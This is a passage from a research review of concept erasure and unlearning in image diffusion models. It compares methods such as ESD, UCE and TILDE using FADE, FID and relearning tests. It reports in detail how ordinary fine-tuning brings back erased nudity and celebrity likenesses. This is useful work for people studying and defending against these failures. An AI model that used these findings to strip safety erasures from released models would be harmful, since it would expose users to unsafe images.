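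A Stable Diffusion model fine-tuned without an artist's style is not a retain-only model, because Stable Diffusion had already trained on a huge collection of web images that almost certainly included real paintings by Monet, Picasso and Van Gogh. Leaving the styles out of later fine-tuning cannot remove what the model learned from those paintings. The test therefore measures whether a method can undo one round of fine-tuning, which is a much smaller task than matching a model trained from random weights without the artist's work.

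The consistent wrong style may also come partly from real Van Gogh paintings in Stable Diffusion's original training data, since blue tones and wavy backgrounds appear in some of his best-known work. George and colleagues report that the "Van Gogh" images in UnlearnCanvas differ from the real paintings in colour, brushwork and composition, and that the benchmark's classifier often fails to recognise images closer to the originals. A retain-only model could therefore draw on the real paintings and still get a high forgetting score.

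Starting from the same weights would also make the retain-only models more alike, because their training would differ only in details such as the order of the images. Models trained from random weights can differ considerably, as they did in Friedrich and colleagues' repeated runs. A FADE of 1 or 2 may therefore be too strict a target for two models each trained from scratch.

The TOFU results do not have this problem. TOFU uses invented authors, so the underlying language model could not have learned about them before fine-tuning. A copy that never trained on them therefore has no knowledge of them.

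### FADE scores for TILDE and its rivals

George and colleagues calculated FADE for every method they compared, averaged over Monet, Picasso and Van Gogh. TILDE had the best score, 130, followed by UCE at 138, Scissorhands at 150 and Concept Ablation at 152. The two versions of ESD scored 200 and 254, EraseDiff 287, DUO 358 and EraseFlow 400. MACE, which had broken the model when removing styles, scored over 67,000.

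They do not give a score for the unmodified model, so their table cannot show whether any method improved on doing nothing. The experiment by Cho and colleagues offers a rough guide, because it used the same three styles and a similar reference. The methods common to both had similar averages:

| Model | Cho and colleagues | George and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 93 | – |
| Scissorhands | 169 | 150 |
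| ESD | 189 | 200 and 254 |
| EraseDiff | 335 | 287 |
| TILDE | – | 130 |

If the unmodified model would also have scored about 93 in George and colleagues' setting, TILDE left the model further from the reference model than it was at the start, though by less than the other methods did. This is only an estimate, because the teams ran the methods separately and George and colleagues removed a single style from each reference model.

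TILDE's target distribution also differs from the one FADE uses as its standard. An energy tilt scales up whatever harmless images the original model already produced for a prompt. On UnlearnCanvas, the classifier found the requested style in every image from the unmodified model, so there was almost nothing harmless to scale up. The retain-only model produces a new style for these prompts, and TILDE's objective does not train for that style. The score of 130 therefore does not measure how close TILDE came to its own target.

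### Continuing to train on the retained data

Someone who still has the retained data can continue the original training on it. Panda and colleagues used this as a baseline when they tested Variational Diffusion Unlearning. They trained for one epoch (one pass through the data) with the ordinary denoising loss and no unwanted images. Their specialised methods had access only to the unwanted images.

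"Removed" is the percentage reduction in unwanted images. The FID compares the model's remaining images with the retained data, and lower is better.

| Unwanted class | Ordinary fine-tuning: removed / FID | Variational Diffusion Unlearning | ESD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit 1 | 90% / 5.9 | 75% / 14.4 | 57% / 66.2 |
| Digit 8 | 94% / 6.2 | 69% / 38.2 | 33% / 55.7 |
| Automobile | 88% / 9.0 | 61% / 30.9 | 9% / 73.5 |
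| Ship | 93% / 10.7 | 72% / 24.5 | 58% / 77.1 |
| Fish | 83% / 13.8 | 59% / 29.9 | 42% / 45.2 |
| Butcher shop | 83% / 16.8 | 67% / 24.2 | 9% / 39.5 |

Ordinary fine-tuning beat all four specialised methods on both measures for all six classes. On a separate set of faces, two of the methods removed slightly more images of people with eyeglasses than fine-tuning did (89% and 90%, against 87%), but their FID was above 275, compared with 10.4 for fine-tuning. Panda and colleagues conclude that specialised methods are useful in practice only when the retained data is unavailable.

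This conclusion is too broad for the experiment. Panda and colleagues removed the parts of the rival methods that use retained data, so that every specialised method faced the same restriction. The table shows that access to retained data helps a great deal, but not that ordinary fine-tuning would beat a specialised method with the same access. Results improved when they followed each method with one epoch of training on just 50 retained images per class. Variational Diffusion Unlearning then removed 89% of the images of digit 1, with an FID of 7.5, which nearly matched ordinary fine-tuning.

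The baseline is well justified in theory because it minimises the same loss as retraining and differs only in its starting weights. With enough training, the model should move towards the retain-only model, but one epoch left between 6% and 17% of the unwanted images.

Fine-tuning on the retained data may work less well for models that take prompts. The models in this test took no prompts, so all their images came from a single distribution, and training on the other classes directly reduced the unwanted class's share. In a text-to-image model, captions for retained images would seldom mention Van Gogh, so training on those images would probably do little to change how the denoiser responds to his name.

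Panda and colleagues counted unwanted images with a classifier, so their results have the same limitation as other forgetting scores. They did not train a retain-only model for comparison. A FADE score for ordinary fine-tuning on retained data would be a useful addition to the UnlearnCanvas results.

### How gradient ascent can overshoot

Many fine-tuning methods use gradient ascent, which raises the model's loss on the unwanted images. *Ascent Fails to Forget* (Mavrothalassitis, Puigdemont and colleagues, 2025) shows that this can leave the model further from the retrained one than it was before fine-tuning.

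The one-pixel dataset from the theory section, with 90% white pixels (+1) and 10% unwanted black ones (−1), shows how this can happen. For a noisy value of 0, the original denoiser's best output f is 0.8, and retraining gives 1. Gradient ascent with strength ρ instead minimises

0.9 · (1 − f)² − ρ · (−1 − f)²

and its solution is f = (0.9 + ρ)/(0.9 − ρ).

With ρ = 0, the unwanted pixels drop out and the answer is 1, the same as retraining. With ρ = 0.1, it is 1.25, which is brighter than white and further from 1 than the original 0.8. With ρ = 0.5, it is 3.5. From ρ = 0.9 upwards there is no minimum, so continued training makes the output grow without limit. Values of ρ below about 0.08 improve on the original, but any amount of ascent gives a worse result than leaving the unwanted pixels out.

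The problem arises because a noisy value of 0 can come from either black or white, and the denoiser has to give one output for both. Making that output worse for black therefore also changes it for white. Mavrothalassitis and colleagues attribute the failure to this kind of statistical dependence between the forget set and the retain set, and even a simple correlation can be enough to cause it.

The dependence is strongest when the forget set is a random sample of the data. A retrained model should do about as well on those images as on any others it has not seen. For example, removing a few random faces from a large dataset before retraining should barely change the model. Gradient ascent would instead make the model do badly on those faces, which would damage its performance on similar ones.

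The detailed example in *Ascent Fails to Forget* uses logistic regression, a simple classification method, so it does not show how often diffusion models fail this way. Results from Panda and colleagues are consistent with that example. Their method combines ascent with a penalty for changing the weights. Between the first and fifth epochs of erasing digit 1, the share of unwanted images it removed rose from 75% to 100%, but FID worsened from 14 to 219.

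*Loss is Not Behavior* (2026) argues that losses and gradients alone do not explain how such damage affects a model's outputs. The paper separates the forget set's influence on outputs for that set from its influence on outputs for retained data. A developer who tracks only the loss on unwanted images would miss the effect on retained data.

### Whether retraining is the right standard

A developer who wants a safe product may care only that unwanted images stop appearing. Panda and colleagues define the aim of unlearning partly as a model that produces nothing in the unwanted region. By that standard, a plain picture is a good response to a request for Van Gogh's style, and no worse than the blue one that a retain-only model might draw.

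A fine-tuned model can be safer than a retrained one and still score worse on a test of how closely the two match. Suppose fine-tuning cut unsafe output to 1%, compared with 16.6% for Friedrich and colleagues' filtered model, and the two models were otherwise identical. If images are classified only as safe or unsafe, FADE would be about 0.47 nats. It would be zero, a perfect match, if the fine-tuned model's unsafe output were still 16.6%.

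The retraining standard is easier to justify when an artist or a private person wants their pictures to have no influence on the model. A fine-tuned model whose outputs match a retrained model's may still carry that influence in its weights, but matching those outputs is a harder test than passing a classifier.

Cho and colleagues also suggest that many methods only hide what a model has learned, which would matter for safety because other prompts or further training could bring it back. They suggest that better measures would encourage developers to build more robust methods. This is a hypothesis, and the UnlearnCanvas experiment did not test whether hidden content was harder to restore in models with lower FADE scores. A safety developer could measure that directly.

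Safety developers still need a standard for harmless images. The original model is often a better standard for them than a retrained one, because its users already know how it behaves. George and colleagues' constrained objective uses the original model this way, so it needs no retain-only model.

### What a comparison from scratch would require

To compare fine-tuning with retraining fairly, a team would train two models from random weights with the same settings, one on all the data and the other on only the retained data. It would then fine-tune the first model and measure how much it differs from the second. Repeating this with several seeds would show how much retrained models differ from one another. The experiments on UnlearnCanvas do not provide this comparison if their reference models started from Stable Diffusion, and Panda and colleagues did not retrain a model from scratch.

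Retraining Stable Diffusion 1 from scratch just once, without the unwanted images, would take roughly another 150,000 GPU-hours. It would also require the original training images, and LAION has withdrawn the dataset that listed them.

A smaller version is much easier, because Friedrich and colleagues have already trained several models from random weights with and without the unsafe images. Another team could request these models and apply ESD, TILDE and ordinary fine-tuning on retained data to the ones trained with unsafe images. It could then compare the results with the filtered models, using both FADE and the rate of unsafe output. A different method might well do best on each measure.

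## Later training: how well each repair lasts

People often train an open image model further after its release, to teach it a cartoon style, a product or a particular face. This ordinary customisation weakens both repairs. It can bring back a concept that the developer had erased by fine-tuning, even when none of the new pictures shows that concept. A model trained on filtered data also produces more unsafe images afterwards, but it had few such images to learn from, so the cause is probably different.

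### Erased concepts return after harmless training

In *Safety Alignment Backfires*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2024) erased nudity from Stable Diffusion 1.4 using ESD and a similar method called SDD, which some of them had helped to develop. They then taught the repaired models an anime style by fine-tuning them on images from three collections: Pokémon, Naruto, and drawings from the Danbooru website that lie close to the boundary between safe and unsafe. They checked by hand that none of the images showed exposed body parts. As a control, they fine-tuned the original model on the same images.

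The table gives the percentage of generated images in which a detector found exposed body parts. "Adapters" means that both the erasure and the later training used low-rank adapters.

| Model | Before | After Pokémon | After Naruto | After Danbooru |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, nothing erased | 56.5 | 47.0 | 53.0 | 52.5 |
| ESD, all weights | 11.5 | 17.8 | 24.3 | 40.0 |
| ESD, adapters | 4.5 | 12.0 | 14.0 | 25.3 |
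| SDD, all weights | 4.3 | 14.8 | 21.8 | 37.8 |
| SDD, adapters | 3.7 | 21.3 | 27.5 | 38.5 |

Nudity increased in every erased model and fell slightly in the original one. The anime pictures therefore undid part of the erasure rather than making models more explicit in general. Danbooru had the largest effect each time, which fits the researchers' observation that the damage grows as the new images get closer to the erased concept. Every erased model still produced less nudity than the original after the same training.

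How people customise a model also affects how well an erasure lasts. When Kim and colleagues erased nudity by changing all the weights and then taught the model the Pokémon style with an adapter, the share of images classified as unsafe barely changed, from 9.2% to 8.9%. When they used adapters for both steps, it rose from 3.9% to 20.0%. Many users train only adapters, so a full-weight erasure may last better for them than the table suggests. These results come from one method and the mildest of the three datasets.

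Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024) tested seven erasure methods in a larger study, *Unstable Unlearning*. They erased 100 celebrities, the film character Iron Man, three kinds of object, or several kinds of unsafe content, then fine-tuned each model on random examples from the same domain, such as photographs of other celebrities. These are the percentages of Stable Diffusion 1.4 images that showed the erased content before and after that fine-tuning.

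| Method | Celebrities | Iron Man | Objects | Unsafe content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 14.4 → 95.0 | 0 → 10.0 | 19.2 → 99.0 | 54.7 → 84.0 |
| SDD | 55.6 → 96.5 | 0 → 10.0 | 0 → 35.5 | – |
| EraseDiff | 0 → 69.3 | 0 → 36.7 | 0.2 → 99.5 | 31.7 → 87.6 |
| Scissorhands | 7.5 → 89.3 | 0 → 13.3 | 39.9 → 99.9 | 40.3 → 84.8 |
| SalUn | 36.3 → 93.9 | 0 → 10.0 | 83.1 → 91.3 | 84.0 → 87.2 |
| MACE | 4.2 → 39.1 | 10.0 → 26.7 | 4.5 → 3.3 | 27.5 → 31.9 |
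| UCE | 0.1 → 0.4 | 0 → 0 | 2.3 → 3.0 | 64.9 → 67.0 |

The celebrity results are the clearest evidence of relearning. A model can't learn what the actor Andrew Garfield looks like from photographs of other people, so a recognisable portrait of him must draw on what the model learned before the erasure. The figures for unsafe content are harder to interpret, because Suriyakumar and colleagues do not report how the same training affected a model with nothing erased. Some of the smaller changes also mean little, such as those for SalUn, which had barely removed the objects to begin with.

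UCE was the exception. Training an adapter afterwards brought back nothing it had erased, and training all the weights brought back only a little. UCE solves directly for new cross-attention weights, without training the model, so that a name such as "Andrew Garfield" maps to a general term such as "a person". Suriyakumar and colleagues think the erasure lasts because the edit is direct and confined to those layers. The method works best when a concept depends on a name, which unsafe content does not. UCE left unsafe content in 65% of images, so later training had little erasure to undo.

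An erased concept can return even when the prompt doesn't mention it. After fine-tuning on other objects, some models that had cars erased drew a car when asked for an aeroplane. This happened with ESD, SDD, MACE and UCE on at least one task. In one test with MACE, erased celebrities began to return after only 20 fine-tuning steps on 250 images.

George, Dasaraju and colleagues (2025) likewise found in *The Illusion of Unlearning* that erased concepts returned even when the later training used general or unrelated prompts. After erasing golf balls, Van Gogh's style, celebrities or explicit content, they fine-tuned the repaired models on ten concepts in turn. None of these three studies covers TILDE, which is newer, and its good balance between forgetting and side effects does not show how long the forgetting lasts.

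### Why a few harmless pictures can undo an erasure

Kim and colleagues suggest that later training first moves the weights back towards the original model. As they trained a model on Pokémon pictures, it began producing more nudity within the first few hundred steps but picked up the anime style more slowly. This is plausibly because the original weights were already good at removing noise from all kinds of pictures. Erasure moves the weights away from that point, so moving them partway back quickly lowers the loss.

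They found more direct evidence in the adapters. They trained an adapter on an erased model, using five photographs of a pair of sneakers, and then attached it to the *original* model. On their test, 62% of the images were harmful, compared with 32% when the adapter was trained on the original model instead. Besides the sneakers, the first adapter had evidently learned a change that acted like the reverse of the erasure.

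Suriyakumar and colleagues offer a mathematical account based on a much simpler, linear denoiser. Consider one direction in image space that represents the erased concept. The noisy value is y = a · x + b · ε, as in the first section, and the denoiser estimates the noise as w · y. They treat w = 0 as successful erasure. The loss and its slope at that point are

loss = average of (w · y − ε)²

slope at w = 0: −2 · (average of y · ε) = −2b

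The slope is not zero, so the first step of further training changes w again. With many directions, their lower bound on this change depends on how much the directions that fine-tuning affects overlap with the erased ones. They conclude that whenever the two overlap, what was erased inevitably returns to some degree.

The algebra supports a weaker conclusion. If the new images have variance v in the erased direction and an average of zero, the loss is lowest at

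w = b / (a² · v + b²)

Suppose the new images don't contain the concept at all, so v = 0. Then w = 1/b, and the denoiser treats everything in that direction as noise and removes it. The weight has changed greatly, but the concept is still absent from the output. The linear model explains why later training alters an erasure, but not why a particular face comes back. Suriyakumar and colleagues acknowledge that the analysis may not extend to nonlinear networks.

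Erased models may also keep much of the information that erasure was meant to remove. *An Illusion of Unlearning?* reports something similar in classification models. Many unlearning methods appeared to work mainly because the last layer's features no longer matched the classifier that used them. If nothing else has changed, a small adjustment could restore the match.

### Keeping the repair separate

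The remedy that Kim and colleagues propose, Modular LoRA, follows from their explanation. The developer stores the erasure as one adapter. A user who wants a new style trains a second adapter on the original model, with the first one detached, and then adds both:

W = W₀ + (safety adapter) + (style adapter)

The style adapter never trains on the erased model, so it has no erasure to reverse. For models erased with ESD, exposed body parts appeared in 6.1% of images with this method and 17.1% after ordinary adapter training, averaged over the three anime collections. For SDD, the figures were 1.8% and 29.1%. The method also reduced the return of Van Gogh's style and other harmful content. In a separate test, the models learned new objects about as well as with full fine-tuning.

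The drawback is that someone has to run the unrepaired model while training the style adapter, and anyone who has the two parts can leave the safety adapter off. This is acceptable for a company that fine-tunes models for customers on its own servers. If the weights are published, the method protects only users who choose to keep the safety adapter on. Kim and colleagues call it an intermediate solution.

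Other researchers are trying to make erasure resist later training. *Mitigating Sequential Reappearance in Diffusion Data-Point Unlearning* (2026) addresses reappearance after repairs that target individual training images. It also cites meta-unlearning, a method meant to prevent a model from relearning an erased concept.

### Filtered models erode too

A model trained on filtered data has no erasure to undo, but later training can still make it less safe. Friedrich and colleagues fine-tuned each of the seven models from their controlled runs for 20,000 steps on Alchemist, a set of about 3,100 pictures that its makers had selected for visual appeal. All four safety classifiers labelled every picture in the set safe, yet unsafe output on the mostly adversarial prompts rose in every model.

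| Original training images | Unsafe share | Unsafe output before | After | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.85 million | 0% | 16.6% | 25.3% | +8.7 |
| 7.94 million | 1.2% | 20.6% | 26.6% | +6.0 |
| 8.24 million | 5% | 25.5% | 29.9% | +4.4 |
| 8.64 million | 9.6% | 26.4% | 32.2% | +5.8 |
| 1 million | 1.2% | 21.5% | 29.3% | +7.8 |
| 100,000 | 1.2% | 23.5% | 33.1% | +9.6 |
| 1 million | 9.6% | 26.2% | 30.2% | +4.0 |

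The four large models kept their order, from the cleanest training data to the least clean, but the differences shrank. The gap between 0% and 9.6% fell from 9.8 points to 6.9. The gap between 0% and 1.2%, which matters most to a developer deciding whether to filter an ordinary dataset, fell from 4 points to 1.3, only about twice its sampling error. The order did not hold across all seven models, because the model trained on only 100,000 images ended up the worst.

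Overtraining could have distorted these figures, because at 256 images per step the models went through the small Alchemist set more than 1,600 times. When Friedrich and colleagues repeated the procedure on different hardware with the SafeCLIP version of the filtered model, its pictures broke down into artefacts that set off the classifier. They therefore ran a shorter test of 1,000 steps, in which the standard filtered model rose from 15.8% to 24.5% and the SafeCLIP version rose by a similar amount, from 9.2% to 18.6%. The standard model's rise was the same as before, so the increase does not depend on extreme repetition.

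The next table compares how much of each repair's advantage remained after later training. The advantage is the percentage-point difference in unwanted output between the repaired model and an unrepaired one given the same later training. For Kim and colleagues' models, the advantage is averaged over the three anime collections.

| Repair | Advantage before | Advantage after | Portion kept |
|---|---|---|---|
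| ESD, all weights | 45.0 | 23.4 | 52% |
| ESD, adapters | 52.0 | 33.7 | 65% |
| SDD, all weights | 52.2 | 26.0 | 50% |
| SDD, adapters | 52.8 | 21.7 | 41% |
| Filtering, compared with 1.2% unsafe data | 4.0 | 1.3 | 33% |
| Filtering, compared with 9.6% unsafe data | 9.8 | 6.9 | 70% |
| SafeCLIP instead of T5-Gemma, both filtered | 6.6 | 5.9 | 90% |

The two studies used different models, prompts and detectors, so the repairs can't be ranked from these figures. But the figures contradict the idea that repairs made by retraining are permanent while those made by fine-tuning are temporary. The safer text encoder kept its advantage best. Friedrich and colleagues infer that the erosion happens in the denoiser rather than the encoder.

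### Relearning or better pictures?

Comparison with the unrepaired models suggests that the two kinds of erosion probably have different causes. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, nudity fell by 5.7 points on average in the original model but rose by 13 to 25 points in the erased models, so almost all of that rise must come from undoing the erasure. In Friedrich and colleagues' experiment, the model trained on filtered data rose by 8.7 points, but the one trained on unfiltered data, which had no repair to lose, also rose by 6. Most of the filtered model's rise therefore probably had a cause other than losing the repair.

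Friedrich and colleagues suspect that the cause is a general gain in realism, the same explanation they consider for newer released models. The filtered model has little unsafe material to relearn, but it could have become better at combining harmless elements into an unsafe picture. That would make it less safe for people who see its images, even though it had relearned nothing.

Some evidence counts against the realism explanation. During the original training, the filtered model's unsafe output fell as its pictures improved, so better pictures can move the measured rate in either direction. To separate the possible causes, researchers could fine-tune the filtered model on safe but unattractive photographs and have people rate the flagged images from before and after.

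An example from Kim and colleagues has the same ambiguity. They fine-tuned FLUX.1, a model from Black Forest Labs, on Pokémon pictures that contained no signatures. When prompts asked for a signature, one appeared in 3% of images before the fine-tuning and 25% afterward. Kim and colleagues interpret this increase as the return of a suppressed ability. But Black Forest Labs has not published how it trained the model, so outsiders cannot tell whether it suppressed signatures. Learning a drawn style may instead have made the model more likely to add them.

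### A relearning test with a retrained control

Fast relearning is evidence of leftover knowledge only if the repaired model learns the concept faster than a model that never saw it. Mandal and Gottwald (2025) made this comparison in *UNO*. They removed the digit 1 from models trained on MNIST and male faces from models trained on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. Then they trained each repaired model and a retain-only model for 50 steps on 20 images of the forgotten class.

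They divided the increase in forgotten-class images by the same increase in the retain-only model. A ratio of 1 means both models gained equally, and a higher one suggests the repaired model still held something useful. On MNIST, the methods scored between 0 and 0.32, so all of them resisted relearning. On CelebA, all four methods scored between 1.33 and 1.53, so the repaired models regained male faces more readily than a model that had never trained on them.

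The methods included Mandal and Gottwald's own, which trains on the retained data and penalizes parallel gradients for retained and forgotten images. It scored 0.27 on MNIST and 1.36 on CelebA, so the dataset made far more difference than the method. They also tried to tell from the loss alone which images a model had trained on. The results were almost the same for the original and repaired CelebA models, although the relearning test suggested that the repaired models still held knowledge of the forgotten images.

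A low score can mean that the method ruined the model. Plain gradient ascent scored a perfect 0 on MNIST, but its FID was 612, compared with about 21 for the original model. A model that can no longer draw digits will not relearn one in 50 steps. The other MNIST methods mostly kept their image quality, though they may have suppressed the digit more than retraining would.

Both sets of models were variational autoencoders, which turn a short list of random numbers into a picture in one pass, rather than diffusion models. Each score also comes from a single run with 128 generated images. On CelebA, all four scores depend on the same retain-only run, so if that model happened to learn slowly, all four would be too high. Mandal and Gottwald repaired a diffusion model trained on ImageNet, but training a retain-only version from scratch would have taken too much compute. They note that ESD resisted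 relearning particularly well there, whereas erased concepts readily returned after ESD in the studies of Stable Diffusion. That resistance is hard to interpret without a retain-only model as a control.

### Steering away from a concept or removing it

*When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two ways an erasure can work. In avoidance, the prompt no longer guides the model towards the concept, but the model could still generate it. In removal, the prompt still guides the model towards the concept, but the model has become unlikely to generate it and produces something similar instead.

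Ordinary tests cannot distinguish avoidance from removal. Lu and colleagues used seven methods to erase ten kinds of object and three artistic styles. With every method, a classifier recognised the erased concept in less than 5% of images when prompts asked for it directly. Suppressed concepts can sometimes still be recovered by other means, and the methods differed widely in how well they prevented this. ESD and UCE behaved mostly like avoidance, while gradient ascent, STEREO and task vectors were closer to removal. The task vector method trains a model to produce more of a concept, then moves the weights the opposite way.

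Removal did more damage to everything else. This table shows how often a classifier recognised unrelated concepts that the models were supposed to keep.

| Method | Accuracy on unrelated concepts |
|---|---|
| UCE | 75.0% |
| RECE | 71.7% |
| ESD-x | 71.3% |
| ESD-u | 70.4% |
| Task vectors | 60.4% |
| STEREO | 52.8% |
| Gradient ascent | 52.2% |

The three methods that most resembled removal scored roughly 10 to 23 points lower than the others. Some loss is expected because the denoiser uses the same weights for many subjects, so making it worse at one also affects related subjects. But part of the apparent removal may be general damage to the model, as it was when MACE erased styles.

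Lu and colleagues also found that gradient ascent and task vectors often led models to generate one consistent substitute for the erased concept, whereas ESD gave more varied images. Retain-only models in the FADE comparison also produced a consistent wrong style, so removal may resemble retraining more closely than avoidance does in this respect. However, Lu and colleagues caution that avoidance can sometimes produce a consistent substitute too.

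Lu and colleagues found that UCE left the concept comparatively easy to recover, yet it held up best when Suriyakumar and colleagues fine-tuned repaired models on harmless pictures. A developer therefore has to test separately for resistance to deliberate recovery and resistance to ordinary customisation. Suriyakumar and colleagues did not include gradient ascent, task vectors or STEREO, so their study does not show whether removal, which does more damage, also lasts longer under later training.
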